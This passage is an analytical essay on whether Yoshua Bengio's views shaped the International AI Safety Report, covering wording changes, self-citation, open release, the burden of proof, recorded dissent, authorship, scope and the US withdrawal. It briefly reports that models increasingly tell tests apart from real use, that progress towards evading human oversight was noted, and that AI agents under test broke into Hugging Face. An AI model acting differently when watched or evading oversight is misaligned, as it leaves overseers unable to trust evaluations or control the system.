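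One small change of wording brought the Report closer to his views. In May 2024 the writers reported that some experts considered loss of control a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The January 2025 edition has "modest-likelihood" in its description of the same position. It also reports modest progress towards the capabilities needed for such scenarios, including ways of evading human oversight. This may be why the wording changed, and the drafts would show who changed it.

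In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use. They concluded that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". Bengio was blunter when discussing the edition in public, saying the models' written reasoning showed this was no coincidence.

### His own papers among the sources

The interim report's writers cited *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper from October 2023, for the claim that highly advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Bengio was the paper's first author, and Sören Mindermann, the interim report's scientific lead, was its last. The report attributes the emphasis on these scenarios to "some leading researchers", and readers have to look up the reference to learn that the Chair is one of them. Bengio had linked to the same paper in his Senate statement.

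The writers treated the paper as one side of a dispute and cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, author of *Why AI is harder than we think*, for the other. They were also careful with the statement on extinction that Bengio had signed in 2023. They mentioned that several hundred AI researchers had signed it, but not that Bengio was among them. They also noted that it did not explicitly refer to loss of control and that scientists' opinions "cannot replace this research".

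The interim edition also cites a paper on AI that is "safe by design", which Bengio wrote with others including Stuart Russell and David Dalrymple, both senior advisers to the edition. The approach is related to Scientist AI, so this is the closest the edition comes to promoting a line of research in which he later had a stake. But the writers said only that the approach "might be able to" provide safety guarantees, and added that such guarantees were not yet possible for general-purpose AI.

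That paper appeared as a preprint in May 2024, the same month as the edition. The edition's criteria for a good source included influence in the scientific community, which such a new paper could hardly have had. But the writers also cited other preprints from the same weeks, so they weren't making an exception for the Chair.

The report's reference list marks with an asterisk every source that an AI company published, and every preprint for which company staff made up at least half the authors. A second symbol could just as easily have marked papers by the edition's own contributors, including the sceptics as well as Bengio.

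### The pace of progress

Bengio gave the senators a range of dates for human-level AI. The summaries of the interim and January 2025 editions give no dates and say that experts disagree even about the near future. The interim edition attributes this to a dispute over current methods. Some researchers think developers can reach human-level AI mainly by training with ever more data and computing power, perhaps with moderate new ideas. Others think today's methods lack something essential, such as common sense or an understanding of cause and effect, and that a breakthrough could take many years. It cites Bengio's paper for the first view and Yann LeCun, among others, for the second.

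Most of the numbers in the editions concern computing power. The interim report projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power used for the largest models published in 2023. The January 2025 edition put the figure at roughly 100 times by 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030. Both also listed possible obstacles, including shortages of data, chips and electricity.

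For the second edition, the writers used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe more specific scenarios. They found it plausible that progress would slow or plateau before 2030, continue at the current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI began to accelerate AI research. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* highlighted the edition's statement that the future pace is "hard to predict".

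The Report is more cautious than Bengio about dates, although his range was so wide that almost nobody in the field could have disputed it. The rise in FrontierMath scores since January 2025 supports those who expected fast progress. The Report gave a lot of space to people who doubted that progress would be fast, which did not exaggerate the danger and may have understated it.

### Open release

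Bengio wanted a regulator to control the open release of models, but the Report's text on this subject draws more on the sceptics' arguments than on his. The interim report uses two papers to set out the disagreement. It takes from Elizabeth Seger and colleagues the point that nobody can withdraw an open model once it turns out to be dangerous. It takes from Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues the points that openness lets many more people find and repair faults, and that the danger depends on "marginal risk", the extra risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or an internet search. The interim report's writers declined to give an overall assessment.

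Eight months later the UK government's edition reported a "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. Kapoor and Seger had joined the writing group by then. A Chair determined to impose his own position would probably not have let an idea associated with the other side become the standard. Still, a regulator of the kind Bengio wanted could also use marginal risk to measure danger.

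The Report supports part of his case. The January 2025 summary warns that once a model's weights, its central components, can be downloaded, there is no way to recall every copy. It also says open release helps research and innovation, including research on AI safety. The second edition moves its coverage of open models from the chapter on risks to the chapter on risk management. In his signed foreword to that edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls "responsible openness" essential.

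Some organisations with a strong interest in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Mozilla Foundation, also reviewed both full editions. They could not veto anything, but they knew the subject well enough to spot an unfair summary.

### Who must prove safety

The interim edition comes closest to Bengio's drug-approval rule when it describes safety cases, which makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software must submit. It says that safety cases "put the burden of proof on the developer", which is almost exactly how Bengio had phrased it. But it describes them as a practice in other industries and does not recommend them for AI. It also warns that safety cases often leave out important risks and require a regulator with enough expertise to judge them.

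The interim passage still favors Bengio's view. It explains how his preferred arrangement works and how it can fail, but it does not describe the alternative used for many products, which can go on sale unless the authorities show that they are dangerous. It also omits the advantages of that alternative, such as lower costs and faster releases. Bengio had considered it in his statement and called it "undesirable" for the riskiest models.

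The interim edition also contains the finding that existing methods "are insufficient to prove that systems are safe". That finding would make Bengio's rule a ban in practice, but the rule was his own, and a government could accept the finding and still reject the rule.

The January 2025 edition presents both sides. It notes that some approaches call for safety measures when new evidence of danger appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. It calls the choice between acting early and waiting for better evidence an "evidence dilemma". Bengio had already taken a position on that choice when he urged the Senate to act despite the uncertainty.

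The second edition keeps the dilemma and adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs has since made a similar argument. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* summarises the panel's argument as a warning that clear evidence may come too late to act on. The summary omits the risk of acting too early, perhaps only because it is short.

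### Recorded dissent and the Report's tone

Only one of the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel, Ciarán Seoighe, appears on the interim edition's "Differing views" page. Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who worked at Science Foundation Ireland at the time, objected in his first note that the edition's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future as open, but he thought the language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the edition's effect on policymakers.

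In his second note, Seoighe asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democracy and the spread of information, and on regulatory approaches that could reduce those risks. He also wanted future editions to discuss assessments of AI's effects on human rights, and called their absence "a significant omission". He did not mention Bengio's advocacy in either note. But he criticised a text under Bengio's control as too gloomy and as covering too little, which is the closest any panel member has come in print to saying that the Report leans towards its Chair's concerns.

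The next edition includes new text that closely addresses Seoighe's first complaint, but it doesn't credit him, so the connection is a guess. Its key findings include a new heading, "AI does not happen to us", and a warning that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism". The introductory pages also state that in most applications AI makes people and organisations more effective.

Neither full edition lists a page of differing views in its contents, though a member's disagreement could still be in a footnote, which the 2024 rules also allowed. Most likely, the longer drafting period gave the writers time to deal with objections, or members decided that a small disagreement wasn't worth a public note. Some may also have objected, lost the argument and kept quiet. The Chair has the final say in such disputes, so the missing page shows only that nobody insisted on a printed dissent there, not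 that everyone agreed. The contributors to the UK government's edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

Panel members may also have lost the right to have a dissent printed before the second edition. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's review of that edition without mentioning any option to record a disagreement.

Later events suggest the opposite complaint, that the Report has been too mild. In the interim edition of May 2024, the writers found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. About two years later, AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face. The finding was probably correct for the systems of 2024. But a review that waits for published research will be late whenever the technology moves fast, and an official who relied only on the interim edition would have been poorly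 prepared for 2026.

The press can also make a balanced text seem more alarming than it is. BetaKit's article on the second edition begins with what AI systems can and can't do, including their trouble counting objects in pictures, but its headline is about growing risks. Seoighe was worried about this kind of impression, which a journalist can create without the Chair's involvement.

### Who wrote the text

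Several of Bengio's allies have been senior advisers to the report. Russell has advised on all three editions, as have Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the other founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Hinton joined for the January 2025 edition. Yao, Zhang and Dawn Song, a senior adviser to the first two editions, co-wrote the October 2023 paper on managing AI risks.

The sceptics have worked on the Report for nearly as long. Narayanan has advised on every edition since May 2024, and Kapoor has helped write both full editions. Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who expects AI to have only modest economic effects over the next decade, has been a senior adviser since January 2025. Their involvement makes it harder to call the Report the work of one camp, though it doesn't prove that they agreed with the result.

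The people closest to the drafting had clearer ties to Bengio. He thanked 13 people for their feedback in his December 2023 statement, and the Report lists four of them in formal roles.

| Person thanked in the Senate statement | Interim edition | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead | Scientific lead | Scientific adviser to the Chair |
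| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer | Lead writer | Special adviser to the Chair |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Secretariat | Secretariat | Secretariat |
| Marc-Antoine Guérard | None listed | None listed | Secretariat |

For the first two editions, both the scientific lead and the lead writer had commented on a draft of Bengio's case for strict regulation. That doesn't mean they agreed with it, and he may well have asked them because they were good critics. He may also have already chosen them for the Report by then. Still, a Chair who wants someone to challenge his judgement needs at least one senior colleague from outside his own circle, and the lead writer is the natural choice.

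The arrangement improved in the second edition. That edition's lead writers were Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Bengio had thanked neither of them in 2023. Mindermann and Privitera advised him during planning, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants to the team.

The writing group also changed, and only four of the interim edition's 16 writers are among the 33 writers of the second edition. Those who left include Shayne Longpre, whose research on the sources and licensing of training data is cited in the interim edition's section on copyright. The newcomers include Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI. These changes fit the Report's new scope, and Bengio had the power to make them as Chair.

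### The narrower scope of 2026

The second edition dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Judging by the previous edition's table of contents, those four subjects had taken up about 29 of the 96 pages in its chapter on risks. The environment alone had about 11 pages, one more than loss of control. The second edition also dropped the sections on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration.

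In the second edition, the section on loss of control shrank from about ten pages to eight, but its share of the chapter on risks rose from roughly 10% to 15% because the rest of the chapter shrank more. An official who reads all of the second edition will spend a larger share of their time on the danger that worries Bengio than a reader of the first edition did, even if every sentence is balanced.

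In his foreword, Bengio gave another reason for the change besides complementing the UN panel's work: careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. The edition also cites the Bletchley declaration, but this is a weaker justification. As the edition acknowledges, the declaration also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy, so it could have justified a broad Report as easily as a narrow one.

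The obvious criticism is that the change suits the Chair's priorities. LawZero, which works on the kind of risk the Report kept, launched during the planning phase. Seoighe had asked for broader coverage of AI's effects on society, but the second edition narrowed its coverage of several subjects. Its planning also relied on advice from Mindermann and Privitera, the colleagues who had commented on the Senate statement.

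Bengio's record on the report's scope is more mixed than this criticism suggests. The January 2025 edition had sections on the environment and on the global divide in AI, two subjects he had wanted the writers to expand. The second edition still covered labour markets, unreliable systems and fake intimate images, and it added a section on risks to human autonomy. It dropped the section on market concentration, which he would have kept if he had chosen topics only to suit his campaign, since the concentration of power was one of his main themes in the Senate.

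The argument about complementing the UN panel is weaker now. Bengio became the panel's co-chair a month after the second edition came out, and the panel's preliminary report also put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, as Tucker and colleagues complained. Bias and environmental harm have therefore lost their sections in one official assessment without gaining much prominence in the other. Bengio could not have known in 2025 that he would lead both, but he is now better placed than anyone to ensure that one of them covers these subjects properly. Publishing an explanation of how each body divides up the topics would be a good start.

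### The United States withdraws its support

The US Department of Commerce supplied a panel member, Saif Khan, for the interim and January 2025 editions. The second edition lists the same nominating countries as the previous one, except for the United States, which leaves 29. Its figure of "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate only because it includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

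When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He said wider international agreement would be better. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether officials objected to something in the text. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so a general retreat from international bodies is a plausible explanation.

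Neither Bengio nor the US government cited his advocacy as a reason. It could have played a part, because he had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence only a few months earlier, and a government keen to speed up AI might not want to endorse a review led by a signatory. But this is speculation, and American officials did not avoid him afterwards. According to Brookings, the White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke at the UN meeting in the summer of 2026 where the panel led by Bengio and Ressa presented its report. She emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Governments attend UN meetings for many reasons, so her presence is only slight evidence that Washington had no objection to Bengio himself.

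The US withdrawal was largely symbolic for the second edition, since the Report did not depend on American support and several American companies still reviewed it. It would matter more for a third edition because, unless the US returns, the panel that checks the Chair's drafts will have no nominee from the country where many of the leading AI developers are based.
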